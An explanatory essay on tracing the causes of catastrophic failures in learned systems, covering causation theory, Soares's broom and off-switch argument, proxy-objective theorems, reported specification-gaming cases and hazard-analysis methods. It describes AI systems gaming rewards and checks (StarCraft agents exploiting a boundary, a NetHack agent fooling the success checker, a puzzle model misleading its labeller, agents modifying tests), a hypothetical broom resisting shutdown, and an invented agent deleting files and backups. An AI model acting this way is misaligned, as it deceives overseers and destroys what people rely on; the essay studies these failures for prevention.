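# Finding the causes of catastrophic failure in learned systems that succeed on routine tasks

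## What a catastrophic failure is, and what it means to find its cause

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards, whereas people write the steps of conventional software and can read them. Chatbots, machine translation and much of the software that drives robotaxis are learned systems, and they do many things that nobody knows how to program by hand. Some also fail at tasks that look trivial by comparison. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI models made mistakes when adding two long numbers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found that models lost count of a row of identical items, typically after about 50. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing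 with the US road-safety regulator. In each case, the rule would fit in a few lines of conventional code. Investigators want to know why the learned system broke it and why its designers did not expect the failure.

### How learned systems work

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights, applies a simple fixed function, and passes the results on. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in each output, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

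A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It takes in text as tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. According to Bie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes two tokens, 123 and 45. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. A language model generates one token at a time and usually picks each one partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

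In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a scoring rule or a human judge gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often use it to train agents, which are systems that act over many steps and observe the result of each action before choosing the next. A robotaxi is an agent, and so is a language model that can open files and run programs on someone's computer.

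Before release, developers usually test a system on examples they held out of training. A high score is good evidence that the system has learned more than the particular examples it trained on. But the held-out examples tend to come from the same source as the training examples, so a kind of case missing from one set is likely to be missing from the other.

### Failure measured by its cost

A catastrophic failure is one whose harm outweighs the benefit of a very large number of successes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) places such failures at the top of a scale of severity. At the bottom are minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service. The harm of a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit, or so different in kind that the two have no common measure.

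Where a common measure does exist, the arithmetic is short. Let each success bring a benefit $b$, let each failure cost $C$, and let $p$ be the probability of failure on any one use. The average value of a use is

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,C,$$

which turns negative once $p$ exceeds $b/(b+C)$. When $C$ is enormous, that threshold is very nearly $b/C$. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car maker who decides that one accident for which its car is to blame outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. On that valuation, a car that fails more than once in 100 million miles is worse than no car at all. A car with one such accident per million miles would have a superb record by most standards and would still be a hundred times too dangerous.

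Catastrophic failure differs from both frequent small errors and failure on hard tasks. The errors of a spam filter that misfiles one message in fifty may add up to a considerable nuisance, but no single mistake wipes out the value of thousands of correct decisions. If a model cannot prove a theorem, its user is usually no worse off than before.

The definition does not depend on how easy the task was, and the same wrong sum can spoil a homework exercise or a drug dose. None of the three opening examples was a catastrophe by this standard, because the adding and counting mistakes happened in experiments and Waymo reported no collisions. They are still worth studying because the same weakness could be catastrophic in another setting, and because researchers can repeat a harmless failure thousands of times, which they cannot do with a disaster.

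### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When a conventional program fails, a programmer tries to reproduce the failure, finds the line responsible, changes it and runs the program again on the same input. If the failure is gone and everything else still works, the programmer can reasonably claim to have found the cause. The method depends on the line being both the instruction the machine carried out and a reason that a person can read.

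A programmer can often still reproduce a failure in a learned system, at least if the random choices are controlled. Finding the cause is harder, because no line in the network contains a rule about school buses. The behaviour comes from a huge number of weights, most of which also contribute to other things the network does. The developers can train the system further on the input that went wrong, but this may change weights throughout the network. A successful rerun then shows only that the system now handles this one input correctly, and whatever caused the failure may still be there.

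This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Conventional programs also fail catastrophically, and the severity scale above dates from 2004, long before current language models. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and external requests and can be very hard to reproduce. The sequence of reproducing a failure, finding the fault, changing the code and rerunning the program therefore describes work on a small program much better than work on a large system such as air traffic control.

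The comparison also makes conventional software look better than it is. Addition is easy for a program because somebody worked out the whole method long ago. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) draws the same contrast for counting, which rule-based systems handle readily and neural networks have to learn. The complaint that a short program could do the task is strong for addition but rather weaker for the school bus. The rule "stay put while the red lights flash" is short, but a program can apply it only if something has already established that the object ahead is a school bus and that its lights are flashing. Programmers have had little success in writing rules for that part, which is a large part of why driverless cars contain learned systems.

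### A cause is something that makes a difference

When there is no line of code to point to, investigators need another way to decide what counts as the cause. Most work with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, even if they haven't read him. He wrote that "we think of a cause as something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001), meaning a difference from what would have happened without it.

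A more practical version of the idea concerns interventions. Someone reaches in, sets one thing to a different value and leaves everything else alone. If the outcome changes, that thing was a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the point with a barometer. A low reading is a good sign of a storm, because low air pressure produces both. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, the storm is no more likely than before. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set and not merely observed,

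$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) > P(\text{storm}), \quad\text{but}\quad P(\text{storm} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{low reading})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

An engineer who notices that a network's failures always occur with a certain pattern of activations has so far found only a correlation. The pattern may cause the failures, or something else may cause both.

The intervention must also affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. Suppose a doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because taking any pill raises their spirits. The doctor's intervention changed their recovery, but the drug was not the cause. Isolating one cause this way is hard in a learned system, where adding a thousand pictures of school buses to the training data may also mean training for longer.

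Some complications from the philosophical literature often come up in investigations. One is chance. A language model that picks tokens partly at random might have failed even without the supposed cause, so investigators should ask whether the failure would have been much less likely without it. Lewis amended his account in this way. Another complication is a backup cause. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds back because he sees the first fire. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, but the first assassin still killed him. Similarly, if a network has two routes to the same wrong answer, disabling one may change nothing, but this doesn't show that the disabled route played no part in the original failure.

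Absences can be causes too. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, the failure to water made the difference. So a missing safeguard, or a kind of example missing from the training data, can be a cause. But the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Most people blame the gardener, because watering was the gardener's job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on counterfactual theories, Lewis held that both omissions are causes but that only one of them is usually worth mentioning. An investigator who names *the* cause of a failure has therefore found something that made a difference and picked it out from the other things that did, often with a view about who should have acted otherwise.

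### Trigger, weakness and spread

A failure can have both a trigger and an underlying weakness. The trigger is the input or event that set off this particular failure. The weakness made the failure possible and may have been there for years. Avižienis and colleagues describe how, in computers, a fault lies dormant until some input activates it and puts part of the system into a wrong state. That state may do no harm if the program overwrites it or never needs it. It may also spread from one component to another, but the system fails only when the effects reach the people who rely on it.

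In *Human error*, Reason (2000), a psychologist writing mainly about hospitals, drew similar distinctions for accidents in general. The operators at Chernobyl triggered the explosion by breaking the plant's procedures and switching off one safety system after another. Reason finds latent conditions behind acts like these, meaning weaknesses that stem from decisions by designers, builders and managers. Defences such as alarms, automatic shutdowns and checks by colleagues all have gaps, and an accident usually needs the gaps in several of them to line up. To prevent accidents, Reason focuses on latent conditions, because people can find and repair them in advance, whereas the exact form of the next trigger is hard to foresee. This advice applies fairly directly to learned systems, since a developer who blocks only the input that caused trouble leaves the weakness in place for the next input.

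Investigators' findings also depend on where they are inclined to look. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* gives the example of the Domino model from the 1930s, which represents an accident as five falling dominoes. Four of the five mainly concern the person involved, so an analyst who follows the model will tend to blame a person. A similar bias could easily affect investigations of learned systems, with specialists in training data finding data problems and specialists in network internals finding internal ones.

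### Four places where a cause can lie

The specification is whatever tells a system what counts as success, whether a written goal, a reward, a set of examples or an instruction. A specification gap is a difference between what the specification rewards or permits and what the people who wrote it wanted. Conventional software has such gaps too, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that people may recognise one only from the damage it causes. A cause can also lie in the training data and process, for instance because some kind of case was rare or absent. It can lie in the computation inside the network, where the right information may be present but have no effect on the output. It can also lie in the surrounding system, which includes the tools the learned system can use, the permissions it holds, and the people, if any, who check its work.

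An invented case shows how these fit together. A county court may delete a case file ten years after the case closes, and must keep every file on an open case. Conventional code could apply these rules to tidy records, but the court's are a jumble of scans, letters and half-completed forms, so it hires a firm to build an agent that reads the files and deletes the expired ones. The agent does well on its held-out test, then clears 400,000 files in a year with only a few trivial mistakes. In the second year, an appeal ruling reopens 212 cases from the 1990s. Over one weekend, the agent deletes all of their files and backups. Some of the people in these cases are in prison, and the evidence existed nowhere else.

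The ruling triggered the failure, but reducing the number of appeals would not be a sensible fix. The firm's reward is a better candidate for the cause. It gave the agent credit for freeing space and applied the same small penalty to every wrong deletion, whether the file was a duplicate letter or the only copy of a confession. If the penalty had matched the harm, the thirty reopened cases in the training data would have had a strong effect on what the agent learned. In nearly all the other training files with case numbers from the 1990s, the case was closed. Three thousand reopened cases would have been enough even with the small penalty. Inside the network, the early layers picked up the word "open" from the status form, but the old case number outweighed it in the later layers. If the status had carried more weight there, the files would have survived. They would also have survived if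 the court had not given permission to delete backups, and a clerk could have restored them in a morning.

Each of the four explanations identifies something that made a difference, so all four are true. But they are not independent, because the reward and the training data produced the computation, which in turn produced the deletions. The permission determined how much damage the agent's error could do, but did not cause the error.

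The most important explanation depends on what someone plans to do next. If the firm corrects only the network's handling of reopened cases, the next version may well learn some other shortcut from the same reward, perhaps about sealed juvenile records. If the court revokes the agent's permission to delete backups, the agent will keep making the same mistakes, but the court can undo them, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. A court that only wants to avoid another such weekend should therefore start with the permission. A second court deciding whether to buy the same agent needs to know about the reward, the data and the network.

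## Theoretical arguments about goals that leave something out

The reward for the court's file-deleting agent did not depend on how much a lost file might matter. Several theorists argue that such omissions are more dangerous than they look, because a system that pursues a goal well will tend to sacrifice things the goal leaves out. If these theorists are right, designers could foresee some catastrophic failures from the goal alone, before building anything.

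### The broom and the cauldron

In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom goes on fetching water until it floods the workshop. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, calls this a fairly realistic picture of AI going wrong. Soares was then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with advanced AI. He imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom, starting with a scoring function that assigns a number to each outcome. MIRI's transcript of the talk gives it as

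$$U_{\text{broom}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty.} \end{cases}$$

The rest of the program is a search. It goes through the available actions, predicts the average score that each would lead to, and outputs one that does well:

$$\underset{a \in A}{\text{sorta-argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U_{\text{broom}} \mid a\right].$$

"Argmax" means the action with the highest value. Soares adds "sorta" because a real system will not have time to check every action.

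Soares finds two faults in this program. First, Mickey left out most of what he cares about. A fuller scoring function would subtract 10 points if the workshop floods and a million if someone gets killed, perhaps add 0.2 if the result is funny, and include many more terms. Second, the program maximizes the *expected* score. Capping the score at 1 doesn't limit the broom's effort, because the broom can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. So the broom will use any spare resources to make success a little more likely.

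Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and that each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. The first extra bucket then raises the expected score by 0.0005, the second by 0.00025, and the $n$th by

$$0.001 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}.$$

The gain from each extra bucket shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the broom never stops. Suppose Mickey subtracts 0.0002 points per bucket. The first two buckets are still worth fetching, but the third would gain only 0.000125, so the broom stops after two. The exact penalty hardly matters, since the broom still stops after nine buckets if Mickey sets it two hundred times too low, at 0.000001.

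If Mickey leaves out the penalty per bucket altogether, there is no such limit. Suppose the workshop floods at the twentieth bucket. That bucket adds about a billionth of a point to the broom's score and takes 10 points off Mickey's, so the harm is about ten billion times the gain. The broom might predict the flood and fetch the bucket anyway, because its score has no term for floods. Even with a penalty per bucket, the broom could reduce its doubt by barring the door against anyone who might empty the cauldron, without losing any points.

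The flood in this example needed both faults, so both are causes of it. A broom that maximised its expected score would have done what Mickey wants if the scoring function had been complete, and a broom with the incomplete function would have put the bucket down if it had settled for 99.9%.

Mickey could try to switch the broom off, but Soares argues that a capable enough system would have a reason to prevent this, since a broom that has stopped is less likely to end up with a full cauldron. An obvious repair is to give the broom a point for being suspended whenever someone has pressed an off button. But now the broom's score depends on the button, and if suspension is easier than filling cauldrons, the broom has a reason to get the button pressed. Soares then considers adding a constant to the score for suspension, so that the broom expects the same score either way:

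$$\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}} \mid a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}} \mid a].$$

This removes the broom's reason to tamper with the button, but also any reason to keep it working. The broom acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and would approve a software update that deleted the button's code as unused. As of 2017, Soares knew of no scoring function that avoided all of these problems.

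### What a float valve does differently

The float valve in a toilet cistern fills a vessel without this trouble. The float rises with the water and shuts the inlet at a set height. A short program with a level sensor can do the same job by pouring while the reading is below the mark and stopping otherwise.

This program is safe because the sensor reading alone determines what it does. It doesn't compare actions by their predicted effect on a score, so once the reading reaches the mark, it has nothing left to improve. It doesn't use the information that the sensor is right only 99.9% of the time. If someone turns off the water, the program can't work out that turning it back on would help.

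The valve can flood the room as badly as Mickey's broom if its float sticks in the low position, because the water keeps running. No part of the broom is stuck, but the valve has a fault that a plumber can find by the ordinary method, since freeing the float stops the flood and holding it down starts the flood again.

A clever broom might cope better with a stuck sensor than the valve does, because it could detect the water on the floor. Soares points out that when a system is wrong about the world, its score usually falls, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake. It has no such reason to correct a mistake in its goal, because it evaluates every correction by the goal it already has. More intelligence should therefore help much more with bad sensors than with terms missing from the goal.

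People accept this risk because the valve is so limited that it cannot fetch water from a well when the pipe runs dry. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more ambitious example, in which someone rewards a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves. An objective that scores outcomes leaves the method open, and the method can cause harm.

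### When an objective mentions only some of the variables

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, put the argument in more general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He argues that if a system is optimising over $n$ variables and its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

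Trade-offs drive variables that the goal omits to extreme values. If giving up a little of an omitted variable yields a little more of one the goal includes, the system gains by making the trade, and it keeps gaining by repeating it until there is nothing left to give up.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about objectives that omit some of what a person cares about. In their model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, and raising any attribute increases $C(s)$. Each attribute also has a minimum value, $b_i$. A robot receives a proxy for $U$ that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

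The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise a mentioned attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

An unmentioned attribute hitting its floor need not be terrible, because some floors are fairly high. The second result gives conditions under which optimising the proxy will eventually push the human's utility below any given level $u$, however low. The states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ must form a bounded set, and some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, and the robot must be able to change it that far.

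Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is their sum. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. Optimisation might then go as follows.

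| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Content diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy (first two rows) | 2 | 10 | 14.14 |
| Utility (all four rows) | 16 | 20 | 14.14 |

The proxy and the utility rise together in the first part of the run. A designer who tested the system only up to that point would have good evidence that the proxy works, but would wrongly expect utility to keep rising. The final loss is not catastrophic, since attributes cannot fall below zero, and utility ends about 12% below where it began. The theorem implies catastrophe only when an attribute missing from the proxy can fall very far, as it can if the proxy omits people's lives.

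### Gaps that learning systems found

Real learning systems do exploit gaps in their objectives. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them. Many of the accounts are in the researchers' own words, and some explain how the researchers found the gap.

In one project, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the agents play. The agents had learned to run out of the area where the learning software controlled the units. This handed the units to the game's built-in AI, which was quite good and won the battles for them. The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

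Another team trained an agent on NetHack, a dungeon game, to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at this, so a 40% success rate looked like a breakthrough. The researchers then found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called the yellow mold and ate it, which made the game's character hallucinate, so nearby monsters kept changing appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success counted it.

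In the third case, a neural network learned to control the magnetic coils of a real tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. It kept the plasma stable partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists who ran the reactor were surprised that it worked at all, and asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it, and the new version kept the plasma stable without the strain.

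In all three cases the score the researchers tracked looked good, and they found the gap only by looking at how the system had achieved it. This fits the theory well, since a score cannot reflect the loss of something it does not measure. The tokamak team also ran a reasonable test of the cause by removing one option and retraining, after which the strain disappeared.

The collection cannot show how common such failures are. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. The researchers also noticed these gaps because the behaviour was strange, so a gap that led to slightly worse behaviour could easily have gone unreported.

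### Testing the premises

The argument needs the objective to leave out something important, and a designer might hope to avoid this by writing a better objective. Marklund and colleagues try to prove that this is hopeless for very capable systems. In a simple version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction $q$ of outcomes are safe, and any given outcome has only a probability $p$ of being achievable, which the designer cannot know in advance. If the system is to end up safe with probability $v$, its objective must contain at least

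$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants. The bracket is related to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ is there because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to cover a long list of alternatives.

How bad this is depends heavily on the numbers. If 1% of outcomes are safe, one outcome in a million is achievable, and the designer wants 90% safety, the formula gives about 5.5 million bits. That is less than a megabyte, which is no obstacle. But for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues guess that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

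The proof also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is safe gives the system no information about any other. This is a strong assumption, because learned systems routinely generalise. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation inside each cluster and none between them. They argue that the bound can stay as large, but their argument depends on a whole cluster being no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. This seems doubtful for a broad cluster such as "every future in which the power stays on". So the theorem gives a precise version of the worry, but it doesn't establish that real objectives need an impossible amount of information. There is much better evidence, including the tokamak case, for the more modest claim that designers regularly leave out something important.

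For an omission to cause harm, the omitted variable must also compete with what the objective rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it does, because in their model every attribute draws on the same limited resources. In practice, some omitted variables improve along with the rewarded ones. A heating controller rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees on as little fuel as possible will also cut emissions, even if nobody thought about them. Russell's "often" is therefore about right, and a designer has to look for the trade-offs one by one.

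The argument also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to their model can prevent the loss. The first is to make the robot keep every unmentioned attribute where it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this requires some way to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for the human to keep updating the proxy so that it always rewards whichever attributes matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing, the world changes slowly compared with the updates, and those attributes matter more than the rest. If the robot may waste resources, the only choice guaranteed to do no harm is to switch it off immediately. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) later recommended building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, rather than giving them a fixed one.

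### Do trained systems maximise anything?

Mickey's broom explicitly searches for high-scoring actions, and the robot in the theorem maximises its proxy. Most learned systems do neither, because a trained network turns inputs into outputs without being programmed to search for the highest-scoring action. Critics can fairly object that a theorem about perfect optimisers may not apply to ChatGPT or a robotaxi.

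Part of the reply is that training is a search for high-scoring behaviour. The StarCraft agents did not have to reason about the boundary of the simulator. Some of them presumably crossed it by accident, the reward went up, and training made the behaviour more likely. Even a crude search can do this. Dharna and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to make a physical circuit produce a steady electrical rhythm. It tried random changes to the circuit and kept those that scored well. Soares, who uses the same experiment, remarks that this "was not a very smart program." It produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The score looked nearly perfect, and the researchers discovered the trick only when they put the output on an oscilloscope.

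The objection still has force, because the amount of optimisation matters a great deal. In the website example, everyone is better off if the process stops partway. Marklund and colleagues prove something similar in their own model. However little information an objective is allowed to contain, some objective, mildly optimised, does better than acting with no information, provided that some of the uninformed options are better than others. Developers already limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early or by penalising a language model for drifting too far from its original version. Too much optimisation can have bizarre results. Dharna and colleagues report that a team at OpenAI accidentally over-trained a language model to write text with positive sentiment, and the model then steered every story it was tested on towards a wedding party.

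A trained system may also pursue a goal other than the one its designers wrote down. Soares compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. If this happens, an investigator cannot learn the system's goal by reading the reward function, and even a reward function that left nothing out would not guarantee good behaviour.

### Do language models fill in what people leave unsaid?

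In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude that writing down what people value is easier than they had thought. He observed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally did what he intended rather than what he literally asked, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. A current chatbot asked how to fill a cauldron will not give a plan for flooding the house, and Barnett did not expect systems in the near future to fail dramatically at such tasks.

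Other people had already argued that GPT-4 should change MIRI's view. According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers replied that these critics had misunderstood the argument. They said MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and the hard part was making it care about them. Soares did make this distinction in 2017, when he said that a system may know a great deal about human wishes as part of its picture of the world without this knowledge automatically changing its objective. Barnett accepts the distinction but thinks the reply misrepresents MIRI's earlier position, since the cauldron talk clearly treats getting the objective right as a serious problem of its own. He has a good case based on the text of the talk, where Soares names the missing terms as the first difficulty and asks how designers can make sure that the objectives they specify are correct.

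Barnett is also right about everyday requests. A system trained on huge amounts of human writing will usually infer that the floor should stay dry, so Mickey's two-line scoring function is a poor model of it. But developers often train such systems further against a score, which can also leave things out. Dharna and colleagues describe a system meant to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple scripts needed sophisticated skills, and the second copied the claims into its labels. This happened even though both models had enough common sense to know what a programming puzzle is. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments from the labeller. Marklund and colleagues also mention recent reports of AI agents that modified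 the tests meant to check their code. Language models have made systems much less likely to misread simple requests, but a training score can still fail to capture its purpose.

### From the theory to an actual failure

A designer can draw some useful predictions from these arguments. The things most at risk are those that the objective ignores, that the system can affect, and that compete with whatever earns the reward. The score and the real benefit may rise together for a long time before they diverge, and nobody will be able to tell from the score when they do. A stronger system may find a gap that weaker ones missed, as the NetHack agent did. In the case of the court's agent, this reasoning would have led the firm to ask what deleting a file destroys, as well as how much space it frees.

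The theory does not answer that question or predict when the trouble will start, and it cannot show that a particular failure came from the objective. When a language model gets a long sum wrong, its training may well have rewarded the correct answer. Marklund and colleagues state that their theorem concerns harm from extraordinary competence, whereas a wrong sum is a case of incompetence. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus is harder to classify, because several causes would look the same to a bystander: its reward might have given too much weight to progress, its cameras might have missed the stop arm, or its training data might have been compatible with several rules about buses.

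An investigator can confidently blame the objective only after changing it, retraining the system with everything else held as constant as possible, and seeing the failure go away. This is feasible for a system that plays a video game but very expensive for a large language model. It also requires someone to have thought of the missing term first, and engineers use hazard-listing methods for this purpose before a system goes into service.

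## Studies of how designers predict failures and what they overlook

Before a system goes into service, engineers often try to list everything that could go wrong with it. Three widely used methods are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault trees, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). If the firm behind the court's file-deleting agent had used all three before the agent deleted anything, it would have found somewhat different hazards with each, but experiments on people who use such lists suggest that it would still have missed many.

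### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the steps of a process and works forward to the harm. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the version that hospitals use. A team from several professions makes a flowchart of the process, then lists the ways each step could fail, with their causes and effects. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability, and how hard it would be to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) and addresses the failures with the highest RPNs first.

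For the court's agent, the worksheet might have included these rows:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attaches a letter to the wrong case | Two defendants share a name | The letter disappears with the wrong file | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 |
| Misreads a closing date | Smudged scan | An expired file stays on disk | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Takes an open case for a closed one | Unusual paperwork | Evidence in a live case is lost | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

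The disaster comes last. Its occurrence score is 1 because the firm has never seen it happen, and its detection score is 2 because a lawyer who asked for the evidence would notice at once that it was gone. By then the agent would have deleted the backups too, so noticing the loss would not help.

Suppose that, in the last two rows, a misread date costs $50 and happens 200 times a year, while the loss of evidence costs $5 million and happens once in fifty years. The average annual cost is then $10,000 for the misread dates and $100,000 for the lost evidence, yet the misread dates have the higher RPN. The scores reduce a 100,000-to-1 ratio in cost per event to a ratio of 10 to 3.

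Shebl and colleagues explain that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. For example, two failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8, with severity listed first, both have an RPN of 192. Raising the severity of each by one point adds 64 to the first RPN but only 24 to the second. The scale also has large gaps. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the highest below 1,000 is 900.

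Some hospitals have tried to avoid multiplying the scores. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* assigns each of the 1,000 possible combinations of scores to a priority band, and puts 395 of them in the top two bands. A cruder rule, requiring action on any failure with a severity of 10 whatever its other scores, would have been enough for the court.

### Fault trees

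To build a fault tree, an engineer writes one disaster at the top and works backward, listing the events that could cause it and then the events that could cause each of those. The engineer joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is sufficient, and with an AND gate if they have to occur together. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the disaster.

The disaster at the top of the court's tree is the permanent loss of an open case's file. For this to happen, the agent must delete the file and the backup must be unavailable, so an AND gate joins the two. Suppose the agent makes such a deletion in one year out of fifty, and a backup fails one time in a hundred. If the two events are independent,

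$$P(\text{permanent loss in a year}) = \frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5000}.$$

But the agent has permission to delete backups, so the same mistake can remove both copies. If it always does, the probability goes back to 1 in 50. An engineer who drew this tree would have good reason to question the permission. An FMEA team could easily miss this problem if it scored the steps one at a time.

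Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) mentions the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. A fault tree gives a badly wrong failure probability if its author overlooks such a connection. Ericson (1999), in teaching slides on the method, recommends drawing the first tree early in the design, while changes are still cheap.

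### System-theoretic process analysis

FMEA and fault trees mostly deal with things that break or go wrong. STPA also covers accidents in which every part does its job and the combination is dangerous. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, goes through its four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses that the people concerned will not accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would produce a loss under the worst outside conditions.
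2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller gets. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. They take each command a controller can give and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about.

In the court's case, the loss is evidence that somebody in prison needs, and the hazard is an open case with no recoverable file. Judges reopen cases, clerks update the status forms, and the agent reads the forms and gives the command to delete. STPA has four standard ways in which that command could be unsafe:

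| How the command is unsafe | Example at the court |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A record stays on disk after the law required its deletion |
| Giving it causes harm | The agent deletes the file of an open case |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a file after a judge reopens the case but before a clerk updates the form |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent goes on deleting all weekend after its first mistake, with nobody on duty to stop it |

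FMEA tends to miss hazards like the delay between the judge and the clerk, because the judge, the clerk and the agent have all done what they were supposed to do and no step has failed. The firm could deal with the delay by making the agent check the appeal court's latest rulings before each run, or by keeping all backups for ninety days. FMEA is better suited to finding problems in the details of a step. Going step by step through how a file is read, for example, is a good way to think of two defendants with the same name, which an STPA team might never consider.

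Both methods would probably have identified some version of "deletes the file of an open case", but neither would have revealed that an old case number could outweigh the word "open" inside the network. Mylius applies STPA to the system around a model and treats what happens inside the model as a separate area of research.

### Recent applications to AI

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI. It covers failures in training data, models and tools, as well as attacks, poor governance and human problems such as unclear responsibility for raising an alarm. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action. These categories give a team somewhere to start, but the team still has to think of the specific failures in each one.

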